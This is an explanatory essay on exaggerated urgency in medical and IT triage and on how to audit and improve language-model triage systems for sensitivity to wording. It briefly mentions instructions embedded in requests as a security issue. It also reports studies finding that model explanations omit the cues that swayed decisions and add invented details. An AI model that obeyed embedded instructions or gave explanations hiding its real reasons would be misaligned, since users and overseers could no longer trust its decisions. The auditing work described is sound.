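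BJGP Life's *Post-Turing clinical relationships* describes how some patients already consult chatbots before deciding whether and how to contact a practice. In the cutoff example, if adding a point took only 0.2 units with an AI assistant's help, anybody could add 10 points and the score would no longer separate anyone. The same assistant could also help the customer writing in a second language set out the facts properly. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people ask for a clear message or a persuasive one, and neither effect seems to have been measured in triage. Text that tries to give the triage model instructions, rather than exaggerate a problem, is a security issue, which the software has to handle by treating everything in a request as information and never as a command.

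### Priority inflation in numbers

The best figures come from hospitals, where doctors mark orders for scans and drugs "stat", meaning immediately. These doctors are professionals and no AI is involved, but the label is just as easy to apply. *STAT Semantics*, a radiologist's column in Diagnostic Imaging, calls declaring an order stat "instantaneous, effortless", unlike everything that has to happen afterwards.

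Anna Trofimova and colleagues at Emory University found that stat brain MRI scans took 23.43 hours on average, while routine ones took 15.46, according to Radiology Business' *RSNA 2017* (2017). They attributed this to the large number of stat orders. The comparison was not randomised, and very sick patients may be harder to scan, but the stat label was clearly not getting scans done immediately, as it is supposed to.

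A high share of urgent orders does not prove exaggeration, though. *Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering* (Cui, Chung and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors at the University of Chicago had marked 51% of 3,345 CT orders stat. In a preliminary review of 227 of these, reviewers judged only 6% inappropriate. But they assessed each order by the ordering doctor's own written explanation, so a doctor who overstated the reason as well as the priority would have passed.

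*Stat! Improving Image Order Priority and Order-to-Completion Time* gives more direct evidence of motive. It reports that doctors at Tampa General Hospital marked scans "stat" to get around delays, or to have them finished before ward rounds or a discharge. The doctors weren't necessarily acting selfishly, since a quick discharge frees a bed.

The numbers for software are weaker. *The Assessor's Dilemma* (Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 152 software engineers about bug reports. About 25% said people on their projects frequently overstated priorities, and another 64% said this happened occasionally. But 15% reported frequent understatement and 65% reported it occasionally, so the labels err in both directions. The researchers recruited whoever they could reach, and the answers are impressions that were not checked against actual bugs.

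IBM's customers set the severity of their own tickets, from 4 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and can change it at any time. They can also escalate a ticket to management for any reason. Montgomery and Damian (2019), in *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?*, studied more than 2.5 million of these tickets and 10,000 escalations, or roughly one escalation for every 250 tickets. Customers evidently don't try to jump the queue every time they can. But the study aimed to predict escalations and did not check whether the severities were accurate, so its data cannot show how much customers inflate them.

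The remaining evidence is mainly anecdotal. ITSM.tools' *How to Reduce the Number of High-Priority Incident Tickets*, an article for service-desk staff, asserts that users usually see their own problem as high priority, and ByteDance's engineers noticed that exaggerated tickets misled TickIt. No one yet knows how often customers overstate a problem to an automated service desk.

### What patients say they do

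The evidence on patients comes from interviews, which can show that something happens but not how often. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 patients and 20 practitioners around Bristol about the forms that British practices use to sort requests. Some practitioners said that patients exaggerated to be seen sooner, and some patients described choosing words for that purpose. "I have to kind of bend it," one said, adding that the phrase "I'm having a hard time" seemed to get her an appointment. The phrase may well have been true, but a patient with the same illness who hadn't learned to use it would have waited longer.

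*Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (Pather, Mash and van Hoving, 2025) reports South African clinicians' accounts of patients who lay slumped in a wheelchair until the nurse had triaged them, then got up and sat in a chair. The waiting times make the temptation to exaggerate easy to understand. Under the local triage scale, a patient with chest pain should be seen within 10 minutes and a non-urgent patient within four hours, but at one hospital non-urgent patients often waited more than 16 hours. Doubting patients can be dangerous, however. One clinician described a young patient with stomach cramps who received the lowest priority, gave up waiting, went to a general practitioner and was dead on arrival back at the hospital that day.

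Patients can feel the same pressure when they fill in questionnaires. In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, a British study of mental health assessments, one young man scored himself 10 on everything because he feared that a lower score would disqualify him. Other participants played down their risk when asked about it. *Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation* describes a patient in Sweden who wondered how much to write in an automated symptom checker "to be taken seriously". This account is the closest of these to automated triage, and it describes uncertainty more than deceit. The exaggerating and minimising patients in *BayesBench* were simulated, so they don't show how common either habit is.

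### Defences and who pays for them

The most direct defence is to ask for something harder to invent than a claim of urgency, such as an error message, a count of affected users or a pulse reading. This helps honest people who write plainly, but only if the system asks, and many systems don't ask enough. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, four symptom checkers asked about 36.9% of the warning signs relevant to 37 invented cases, while primary care doctors asked about 71.8%. If the system doesn't ask about a sign and the patient doesn't mention it, it isn't counted. Asking for evidence also delays people who don't have it to hand, such as a patient with a fever but no thermometer.

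Clearer definitions are easy to introduce and seem to help. Tampa General defined its priorities, made doctors confirm that their order fitted the definition, and added a middle level, "ASAP", for scans that were pressing but not emergencies. *Defining Imaging Priority Categories Decreases Number of Stat Orders* reports a similar scheme that cut the share of head CT scans ordered stat from 68% to 47%. The middle level lets people ask for a prompt scan without overstating its urgency, but it will also lose its meaning if "ASAP" scans turn out to be slow.

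A support desk can also demand more from customers who choose the top severity level. Azure customers who choose Severity A must commit to working on the problem with Microsoft's engineers around the clock until it is solved, or Microsoft may lower the severity. A company whose business has stopped would probably be working through the night anyway, while one with a minor fault has a reason to choose a lower level. The rule is hardest on a small firm that has a serious problem and only one engineer to work on it.

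Charging money works on the same principle. Suppose fast service saves four hours, which are worth £4,000 to a business that has stopped and £40 to a user with a minor fault. At any price in between, only the business pays. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) cites proofs that prices can be set so that every customer does best by buying their true priority. But this ranks customers by how much money they would lose by waiting, which in medicine would favour the rich over the sick.

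Limits on urgent claims, such as one per customer per month, are simpler, but they fail when emergencies cluster. If each customer has one real emergency a month on average, at random times, about 26% of customers will have two or more in a given month. Patients with a serious chronic illness would use up their urgent claims first.

Later review leaves the first claim alone and checks it afterwards. Reviewing alone may not be enough, as Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues found when they simulated bug reporters who wanted as many of their bugs fixed as possible. Even with gatekeepers who caught 90% of false priorities, the reporters' best strategy was to inflate. The likely reason is that being caught cost them nothing. If a false claim gains *g* when it succeeds, reviewers catch a share *d* of false claims, and each one caught costs the writer *p*, then lying pays whenever

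(1 − *d*)*g* > *dp*.

With no penalty, lying is the better strategy for any *d* below 1. At *d* = 0.9, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter it, but at *d* = 0.5 the penalty has to exceed the gain. In the simulation, honesty became the reporters' best strategy once developers checked each bug's priority after fixing it and a false priority lowered the reporter's reputation by 20%. Developers were then slower to attend to that reporter's later reports.

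Hospitals have tried penalties on a larger scale. According to Tucker (2023), in *Important notice about STAT Radiology Studies!!*, a company that read scans for Upstate, a hospital in New York State, threatened in 2023 to end its contract unless needless stat (urgent) orders fell dramatically. The hospital told doctors that it would review their ordering.

Penalties are fair only if reviewers judge writers by what they could have known at the time. The American insurer Anthem had a policy of refusing to pay for emergency visits that ended in a non-emergency diagnosis. *Analysis of a Commercial Insurance Policy to Deny Coverage* questions the policy's assumption that patients can tell beforehand whether their illness is an emergency. In the earlier head-injury example, 6% of patients had a dangerous injury, and it was right to treat everyone as urgent. A review based on the final diagnosis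 would count the other 94 of every 100 as false alarms and penalise them for acting sensibly.

A reputation score also lets one mistaken judgment affect later ones. An anxious patient who honestly reports every pain as terrible would be penalized, and the score would become another label in the record, like "frequent visitor". A service desk can accept that risk when the worst result is a slow reply about a monitor, and it can offer an appeal to a manager, as Connecticut College's *Ticket Priority Matrix* does. But a patient who has a heart attack after nine other complaints may not have time to appeal.

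## How to audit a triage system for surface cues

A service desk can measure how much the word "urgent" raises a ticket's priority by adding the word to old tickets and running them through its triage system again. This kind of audit needs no access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital or company can audit a system it has bought. The result depends on what the auditors change, who checks the changes and how they count the answers.

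### Tests borrowed from software engineering

The standard method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. Software testers often judge a program by what it returns for a given input, without looking at its code. CheckList applies three tests of this kind to language models:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with known answers. A ticket reporting that every server is down should come out as critical.
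- An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the answer the same, such as changing the customer's name.
- A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should move the answer a known way, such as increasing the number of people who cannot work.

Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so they work on unlabelled cases. This is useful in triage, where recorded priorities are often wrong.

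These tests can expose basic faults in products that score well on ordinary benchmarks. Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets aimed at airlines and ran them through commercial software that rates how positive a text is. Google's rating went up noticeably in 34.6% of cases. A Microsoft team found many new bugs in about five hours in its own product, which had already been tested extensively. In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 serious bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

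*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) extends the method to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and newer tools generate the edits or search for cues automatically. Most experiments on tone and labels in triage run invariance tests without directional tests, so they don't show whether the model changes the priority correctly when the relevant facts change.

### Step 1: Choose the cues and the facts

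The auditors start by listing cues and facts separately. The cues are things that should not affect priority, such as the word "URGENT", capital letters, an apology for bothering the staff or a relative's opinion that it is nothing serious. The facts come from the written policy. A desk that uses the impact and urgency grid would list the number of users affected and whether they can still work, and an emergency department would list vital signs and high-risk symptoms. If the policy gives VIPs priority, a job title goes on the list of facts.

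People can list only the cues they think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for cues in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model read 30 applications and suggested features that might sway a decision. The system then tested each feature on up to 2,500 applications by writing versions with more and less of it. It found effects from writing formality and English proficiency, which earlier manual studies had not covered. Nobody seems to have run this search on triage, where both are obvious cues to test.

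Testing more cues leads to more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 harmless cues will produce one "significant" effect on average. The simplest correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, is to divide the threshold by the number of cues, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20.

### Step 2: Build two sets of minimal pairs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of 5,000 people uses the grid from the first section. The auditors take 400 old tickets in which one user has a problem. In 200 of them the problem blocks the user's work, which the grid makes 3 – Moderate, and in the other 200 it only impairs the work, which makes 4 – Low. They then make two copies of every ticket:

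- The wording copy has "URGENT" at the start of the title, and the priority should stay the same.
- The fact copy says "300 users" instead of "one user", and the priority should rise by one level.

The auditors left out tickets about inconveniences. In this grid, an inconvenience is low priority whether it affects one user or several, so the fact copy of such a ticket should have the same priority as the original.

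Both copies are needed because a useless model can pass either test alone. A model that rates everything "High" passes every invariance test, and a model that raises the priority after any edit passes every directional test.

The auditors should also run the copies through the system as it works in practice, with the same prompt and answer format. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three small open models the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, rewritten as patients' messages. Gemma 3 4B scored about 17 points higher when it could answer freely than when it had to pick a letter, while Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity as they processed the case could pick out the emergencies about equally well in both formats. The clearest differences appeared when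 the model chose its answer. A multiple-choice audit of a system that writes to patients in prose could therefore find faults the patients never meet, or miss ones they do.

If the system holds a conversation, each pair should consist of two whole conversations, and the auditors can delete or reorder turns, as Srirag and colleagues did.

### Step 3: Have experts confirm the severity

An edit that looks harmless may change the case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician check their 60 patient-style rewrites, and 8 had changed the urgency or the content. Four softened signs of urgency, two weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one told the story from a relative's point of view, and one added "I don't have labs".

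At that rate, about 53 of 400 rewritten tickets would have a different severity, which could explain many of the changes an audit finds. Adding one word is less likely to change the meaning than rewriting a message, but the edit still needs to be checked. A language model can do this more cheaply. In *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, a separate model judged whether each pair meant the same. However, the judge may overlook the same subtle changes in meaning as the model that made the edits.

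The experts should assign each case a priority level without seeing the system's answer, and no expert should see two versions of the same case. The auditors can then repeat the analysis on the pairs whose two versions the experts gave the same level, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with physicians.

The fact copies also need checking, because a real change can be too small to affect the priority. In the nurses' teaching case, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain stayed at level 3 despite a heart rate of 102, which is above the ESI warning line. If the experts would not change the patient's level, the model should not fail for keeping it the same.

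An audit needs more than one expert. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician about 15 contested answers, the physician's own choice fell within the range accepted by the original study for only 6 of them.

### Step 4: Separate the cue from randomness

In the invented audit, adding "URGENT" raises the priority of 60 tickets and lowers that of 12. So 72 of the 400 tickets change, or 18%, and the net upward shift is (60 − 12) / 400, or 12 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether the direction could be chance. It ignores the tickets that stayed put and compares the rises with the falls:

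(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 2,304 / 72 = 32.

If the word did not tend to push tickets up or down, this number would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of audits. A value of 32 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million audits. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 8 to 16 points.

The test measures only the net direction of change, so 36 rises and 36 falls would give a net shift of 0 even though 18% of the tickets had changed. Changes also cancel out in practice. In *perturber*, an edit that swaps easily confused words changed around 50 answers on each model but left every model's accuracy almost the same. The auditors should therefore report the rises and the falls as well as the net shift.

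Some of the 72 changes may have nothing to do with the edit, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another day. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models answered the same queries twice, and 5.37% of the results differed. The rate ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 of 294 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so each system needs its own measurement. Two runs are also too few, because a temporary problem at the provider during one of them would look like ordinary randomness.

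At a 5% rate, 20 of the 400 tickets would change without any edit, roughly 10 up and 10 down. That could account for most of the 12 falls but not for a surplus of 48 rises.

To reduce randomness, Gourabathina and colleagues asked each model three times and took the majority answer. This gives a less noisy estimate of a cue's effect, but it makes a live system that asks only once look more accurate than it is. If a model gets a case wrong in 20% of runs, a majority of three is wrong in only about 10%.

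Repeated runs still can't show that the cue itself caused the change, because a model may react to any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. They then reanalysed part of the MedPerturb data, comparing each change of gender or tone with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words. Matching the size of the edit matters because heavier paraphrasing raised the share of changed answers on the home-care question from 6% to 14%.

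Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful tone in the smaller of two Llama models. With repeated runs as the baseline, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded the models' ordinary randomness, but 12 of those 14 differences disappeared when paraphrases were the baseline. This supports the suspicion that much apparent sensitivity to gender or tone is sensitivity to rewriting.

The test could have missed a real effect of tone, because it used only 100 cases and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. It does catch large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time.

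A suitable control for the tickets is a neutral word in capitals, such as "REQUEST". If "REQUEST" also raises about 60 tickets and lowers about 12, the model is reacting to capitals or to any extra word, and teaching it to ignore "urgent" would waste effort. If "REQUEST" raises 11 and lowers 10, the meaning of "urgent" is the likely cause.

### Step 5: Count both kinds of error at each severity level

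Changing "one user" to "300 users" should raise all 400 tickets, but it raises only 260, or 65%. To see what this does to the queue, the auditors compare every answer with the grid. A possible breakdown is:

| Tickets | Version | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work blocked (200) | Original | 20 | 20 |
| | "URGENT" added | 20 | 35 |
| | 300 users | 80 | 6 |
| Work impaired (200) | Original | 0 | 30 |
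| | "URGENT" added | 0 | 56 |
| | 300 users | 40 | 10 |

The word "URGENT" increases over-triage from 50 tickets to 91 and leaves the number of under-triaged tickets at 20. The larger fault is that the model misses the scale of a problem, which leaves 120 tickets under-triaged when 300 people are affected. (The 120 differs from the 140 tickets that failed to rise. In 34 of those, the model had overrated the original and so ended up right, while 14 others rose but were still too low.)

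The model does use the facts, since the number of users affects the priority of far more tickets than the word "urgent" does. But the two faults make each other worse. One person whose work is only impaired can write "URGENT" and reach Moderate, the same level the model gives some failures that have stopped 300 people from working. A desk that ran only the wording test would probably try to make the model ignore "urgent", which would leave those larger failures at Moderate.

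Auditors need separate figures for each severity level because overall rates can hide the most dangerous errors. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 78 vignettes from the extended ChatGPT Health data. DeepSeek-R1 7B under-triaged 43.6% of all cases but 66.7% of clear emergencies.

There were only 12 of those emergencies, so a single case moves the rate by eight percentage points. If a model misses 5% of emergencies, a test with 12 emergencies has a 54% chance of finding no misses, while a test with 60 has a 5% chance. Auditors should therefore include far more severe cases than would arise in an ordinary week.

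### Rankings that contradict themselves

Some systems rank patients by comparing them two at a time, as in PMR-Bench. These comparisons can form a *circular triad*, where the model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla and Carla ahead of Ana, so no queue can satisfy all three judgements.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use circular triads to test whether a model's comparisons are fit to build a queue from. Their measure, the *coefficient of consistency*, dates from 1940:

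ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. For *n* patients, *T*ₘₐₓ is (*n*³ − *n*) / 24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*) / 24 if *n* is even. With three patients it is 1, so the cycle of Ana, Ben and Carla gives ζ = 1 − 1/1 = 0, and any other set of answers gives 1.

Three patients are too few for a useful test, because a model that chose at random in each pair would avoid a cycle three times out of four. Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of patients and comparing every pair. They used 30 patients, which requires 435 comparisons and allows up to 1,120 circular triads.

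They also tested three small models on 500 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. Llama 3 8B scored 0.90, a DeepSeek model of the same size 0.84 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.82. In a group this large, choosing by coin toss would score about 0. A score of 0.90 means about 2.5% of all trios are circular.

Pokharel and colleagues also measured how well the rankings from two runs agreed, and they stress that the best model on one measure can be the worst on the other. This contrast is very weak for the emergency patients, because agreement between runs was 0.897 for Qwen, the "best", and 0.895 for Llama, the "worst".

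A high coefficient doesn't show that a ranking is right. If a model ranks patients only by how many exclamation marks they wrote, and Ana wrote five, Ben three and Carla none, it puts Ana ahead of Ben and Carla, and Ben ahead of Carla. There is no cycle, so ζ is 1, even if Carla is the only one in danger. The same holds for any model that gives each patient a score and always prefers the higher one, whatever the score measures. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a judge "biased in a perfectly consistent way". A low coefficient is a reason to distrust the ranking, but only minimal pairs can show whether a consistent ranking follows the facts.

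### Whether the stated reasons reveal the cue

When a word like "URGENT" affects a model's triage decision, the model's explanation often doesn't mention it. Explanations therefore can't replace an audit, even though most chatbots will give one if asked and reading it takes much less work.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the written reasoning whenever an edit reversed a decision. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. For one application, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. A triage model could similarly call the same borderline heart rate reassuring in a calm patient and worrying in a frightened one. Models did cite some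 other features that affected their decisions, so explanations can help identify cues, but a cue's absence from an explanation is weak evidence that it had no effect.

Marimuthu and colleagues examined a different failing, in which explanations include details the patient never gave. ChatGPT Health was the most accurate system in their test, at 84.6%, yet 69.2% of its explanations included such details. One of the small models, Mistral 7B, generated an explanation citing a high blood-clotting result for a man who had reported no test results.

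The 69.2% is probably too high as a rate of invention. The judge was another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and was told to flag any clinical detail that wasn't in the message, even a reasonable inference. One of the paper's two showcase errors is also debatable. The paper calls possible postpartum depression in a new father "biologically impossible", although fathers can become depressed after a birth. The study also left out the relatives' remarks that had swayed ChatGPT Health, so the results cannot show whether the explanations would have mentioned those remarks. They do show that a reviewer should check an explanation against the record.

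A more direct test is to remove a reason the model gave and check whether its answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and 19.2% did when the deleted concept was a symptom.

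Bolla and colleagues conclude that most of the cited reasons did not drive the answers. But a patient with a drooping face, slurred speech and a weak arm is probably having a stroke, and deleting any one of those signs should not change the answer. Each sign would then be counted as unused, even though the answer depends on the three together.

The measure also gives unstable models higher scores, because it counts a random change in the answer as evidence that the deleted concept mattered. This may partly explain why models that gave steadier answers scored lower. Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that steady answers can come from a stable shortcut. That is possible, but deletion alone can't show which explanation is right.

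Minimal pairs avoid much of this difficulty because the auditors know exactly what changed. For the 60 tickets that rose in the example, they can count how many explanations mention the word "urgent". If most cite "serious impact on the user's work", which was the same in both versions, staff who rely on the explanations will not notice the problem.

### Checks on a live system

An audit before launch uses old cases, but customers, software and the model itself keep changing. Little published evidence shows how triage models behave in daily use, and Gourabathina and colleagues do not study when clinicians override them, leaving that to future research. An organisation can still learn a good deal from its own records.

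The most valuable record is of what happened in each case, such as how many users a fault affected or whether a patient needed intensive care. If a system handles tone well, calm and alarmed cases at the same assigned level should turn out about equally serious. If 3% of calmly written low-priority tickets prove critical, compared with 1% of alarmed ones, the system is probably ranking calmly written tickets too low.

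Outcomes can mislead, though, because a patient the system correctly prioritizes may recover quickly and look like a false alarm. A good match with outcomes can also hide a bias, as it did with DeepSeek-V3.1's preference for men.

*Overrides*, the cases where staff change the priority the system assigned, are available sooner than outcomes. If staff keep lowering the priority of tickets that contain "URGENT", the system is probably overrating the word. But staff can only correct the cases they look at. The staff votes on TickIt had the same limitation, since they covered only escalated tickets. Staff may also react to the same wording as the model. A fall in overrides could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking.

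Somebody has to read a random sample of low-priority cases to find serious ones that the system has ranked too low. Suppose a desk marks 8,000 tickets a month as low priority and 1% of them are serious, so 80 serious tickets are missed each month. A sample of 200 will contain about two of them on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. If a sample of 300 contains none, the desk can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The reviewers should not know which priority the system gave, and they should read the cases within hours, while there is still time to help.

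The desk can also repeat the audit on live traffic. Each week it copies a few hundred new tickets, adds or removes a cue, and runs the copies without affecting the queue. This gives early warning of problems when the supplier updates the model or somebody rewrites the prompt.

### What an audit can miss

Passing these tests does not prove that a system is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness, writing that a model that passes is only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A model might also ignore capital letters and job titles on their own but react when a director writes in capitals. With 20 cues, there are 190 such pairs to test.

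Auditors should compare a triage system's scores wherever it provides them, because a surface cue can shift a score without changing the assigned level. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%, but changed its final answer less than one percentage point more often than a paraphrase did. In a triage system with four or five levels, a shift like this would rarely change the level. If the system sorts the queue by a continuous score, however, the same shift could move a patient behind several others.

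A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it. A model that has learned to ignore "URGENT" may still react to "ASAP" or "my boss is furious", so the auditors should keep some cues secret and replace them once the developer has seen them.

Edited records also cannot test whether a system asks for a fact that nobody has mentioned, such as the worsening symptoms behind a request for a refill. A system that never asks will give every version of the request the same low priority and pass the invariance test. To find this fault, auditors need a simulated patient, as in *PatientAgentBench*, who reveals the symptoms only when asked.

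## Ways to make triage depend on the facts

When an audit shows that wording sways a triage system, the easiest response is to change the prompt. The results have mostly been disappointing, including when Srirag and colleagues told models to plan before answering. Other remedies change what the model reads, how it learns or who checks its answers. Almost all the trials come from medicine. Most of them measured accuracy without varying the wording, so they can show that a remedy improves triage but rarely that it removes a shortcut.

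### Better judgement or more caution

A remedy can increase the number of emergencies a model catches without improving the model's assessment of any case. In a hypothetical example, a system sorts 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need urgent care.

| System | Urgent patients marked urgent | Urgent patients marked routine | Routine patients marked urgent | Routine patients marked routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
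| Original | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 |
| Random promotion | 95 | 5 | 720 | 180 |
| Better reading | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |

Random promotion moves three in four of the patients the original system marked routine into the urgent queue, chosen by lot. Under-triage falls from 20 patients to 5, the same as with better reading. But the urgent queue grows from 260 patients to 815, compared with 275 with better reading. Under random promotion, most urgent patients will therefore probably wait longer than before.

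Some extra over-triage can be justified. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and modelled AI-assisted triage of 10,000 emergency visits, projecting 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms, or three to four false alarms for each extra patient found. That would be well worthwhile if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier head-injury example. However, the projection depends on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has observed these effects in a hospital.

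### Restating the message in clinical language

One remedy is for a model to rewrite the message in neutral language, then triage the rewrite without access to the original. The calm and alarmed tickets about the broken monitor could both become "One user's second monitor has failed. The user can work on the laptop screen."

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested this on 1,000 medical exam questions. A language model retold each case in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work troubles and the other by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Three physicians checked the retellings of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts.

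All 12 open models tested were less accurate when a patient told the story. The clinical version of one dementia case said "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models diagnosed it correctly. The version in the second patient's voice said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose a dementia known for causing hallucinations.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 11 models that could produce usable rewrites.

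| Method | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step first | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form first | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite first | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Rewriting halved the gap and made the models 3.9 points more accurate on the patients' accounts. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy just as much on those accounts and also improved it on the clinician's version, so these results give a clinic interested only in accuracy no reason to prefer rewriting. The advantage of rewriting is that the models more often give the same answer for the same illness, however the patient describes it. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

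The fixed form also halved the gap, but by making the models worse on both kinds of account. Overall, they were 7.1 points less accurate with the form than with rewriting. The form kept only 72% to 73% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 81% to 84% for the rewrites, and had no field for remedies a patient had already taken.

Rewriting creates a different problem because models add details that the original did not contain. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, the model gave a numerical age that the account had not stated, typically off by about eight years. It also added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of rewrites for one patient voice and 19% for the other. An invented heart rate could change an ESI level by itself. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing only values that appear in the source and keeping the original message visible to the clinician.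 A simple program could check the numbers, though it would also flag a correct age that the patient had given in words.

Their prompt also told the models to drop emotion. This is reasonable for an exam question but risky in triage, where severe distress can justify ESI level 2. A triage rewrite should probably record "reports pain of 9 out of 10 and is very frightened" as a fact without copying the tone. Rewriting cannot reveal whether a claim is false, so a desk would still need the defences against exaggeration described earlier.

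The size of the benefit is uncertain even for diagnosis. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the model that wrote them used a more random setting, so the accounts differed in more than voice. The second step also restored the exam's original question, which explains part of the gain. In the 207 cases where both patients' accounts already contained that question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

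### Looking up guidelines and past cases

*Retrieval-augmented generation* means finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built such a system for a Hong Kong hospital that uses five triage categories. The model, DeepSeek-V3, summarises the nurse's note and selects up to two sections of the local triage guidelines. It then predicts which specialty will treat the patient, so that the system can search 3,000 past visits for similar cases. Finally, it makes separate recommendations from the general definitions, the guidelines and the past cases, and reconciles them.

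On 236 real patients, retrieval raised agreement with senior nurses from a QWK of 0.801 to 0.902. Two of those nurses agreed with each other at 0.887. The next table groups the five categories into immediate, urgent and non-urgent bands. Each cell gives the counts for the three bands, calculated from the published rates.

| Nurses' judgement | Prompt only | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (46 patients) | 46 / 0 / 0 | 43 / 3 / 0 |
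| Urgent (82 patients) | 38 / 40 / 4 | 13 / 69 / 0 |
| Non-urgent (108 patients) | 2 / 28 / 78 | 0 / 17 / 91 |

With retrieval, over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30, and under-triage barely changed, from 4 to 3. Without retrieval, the model recognised all 46 immediate patients, partly because it put 86 people in that band, and its four under-triage errors were all in less urgent bands. With retrieval, it was more selective, and all three patients it under-triaged were immediate. None of them was among the 13 patients whose illness proved life-threatening. At this hospital, an urgent patient waits about half an hour and a non-urgent one about four hours, so it isn't obvious which set of under-triage errors is worse.

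The results are more encouraging when triage is compared with what happened to the patients later. Of 130 patients who needed substantial treatment, admission or more, the system with retrieval placed 124 in the top three categories, while the nurses on duty had placed 117 there. It correctly gave a low priority to 77 of the 96 milder cases, and the nurses to 78. The system therefore found seven more of the sick patients with only one more false alarm, as we would expect if it were reading the cases better.

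Past cases helped more than guidelines overall, especially in the two middle categories, while guidelines helped most with the sickest patients. But past cases could also introduce surface-cue shortcuts, because each comes with the category that staff gave it. If staff had underrated frequent visitors, the model would be given those decisions as examples to follow. The model read nurses' notes rather than patients' messages, and Wong and Wong did not vary the wording. The system took about a minute per case.

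A stricter version has a program make the final decision, as in the software-flaw test by Al Haddad and colleagues. The models' poor agreement in that test shows that a fixed rule cannot correct wrong answers about the facts.

### Adding the patient's history

A mild headache is more worrying in someone who had a mini-stroke six months ago, so triage can depend on the patient's history. For a support ticket, the equivalent is to look up the affected product or the monitoring data before deciding. TickIt names the product only after it decides.

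*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulated an outpatient department in Jabalpur, India, with 368 invented patients. Claude Sonnet triaged all of them and escalated 118 of the 120 who had a medical history on file.

All 120 patients had mild symptoms that hid a real danger, so a rule could have scored 120 by escalating anybody with a history, whether or not the history was relevant. The model was not cautious towards everyone, since it over-triaged 6.5% of the other 248 patients and under-triaged 24.6%. But it may still have been cautious towards everyone with a history. To find out, Gupta and colleagues would have needed patients with harmless histories, such as somebody with the same headache who once broke an ankle.

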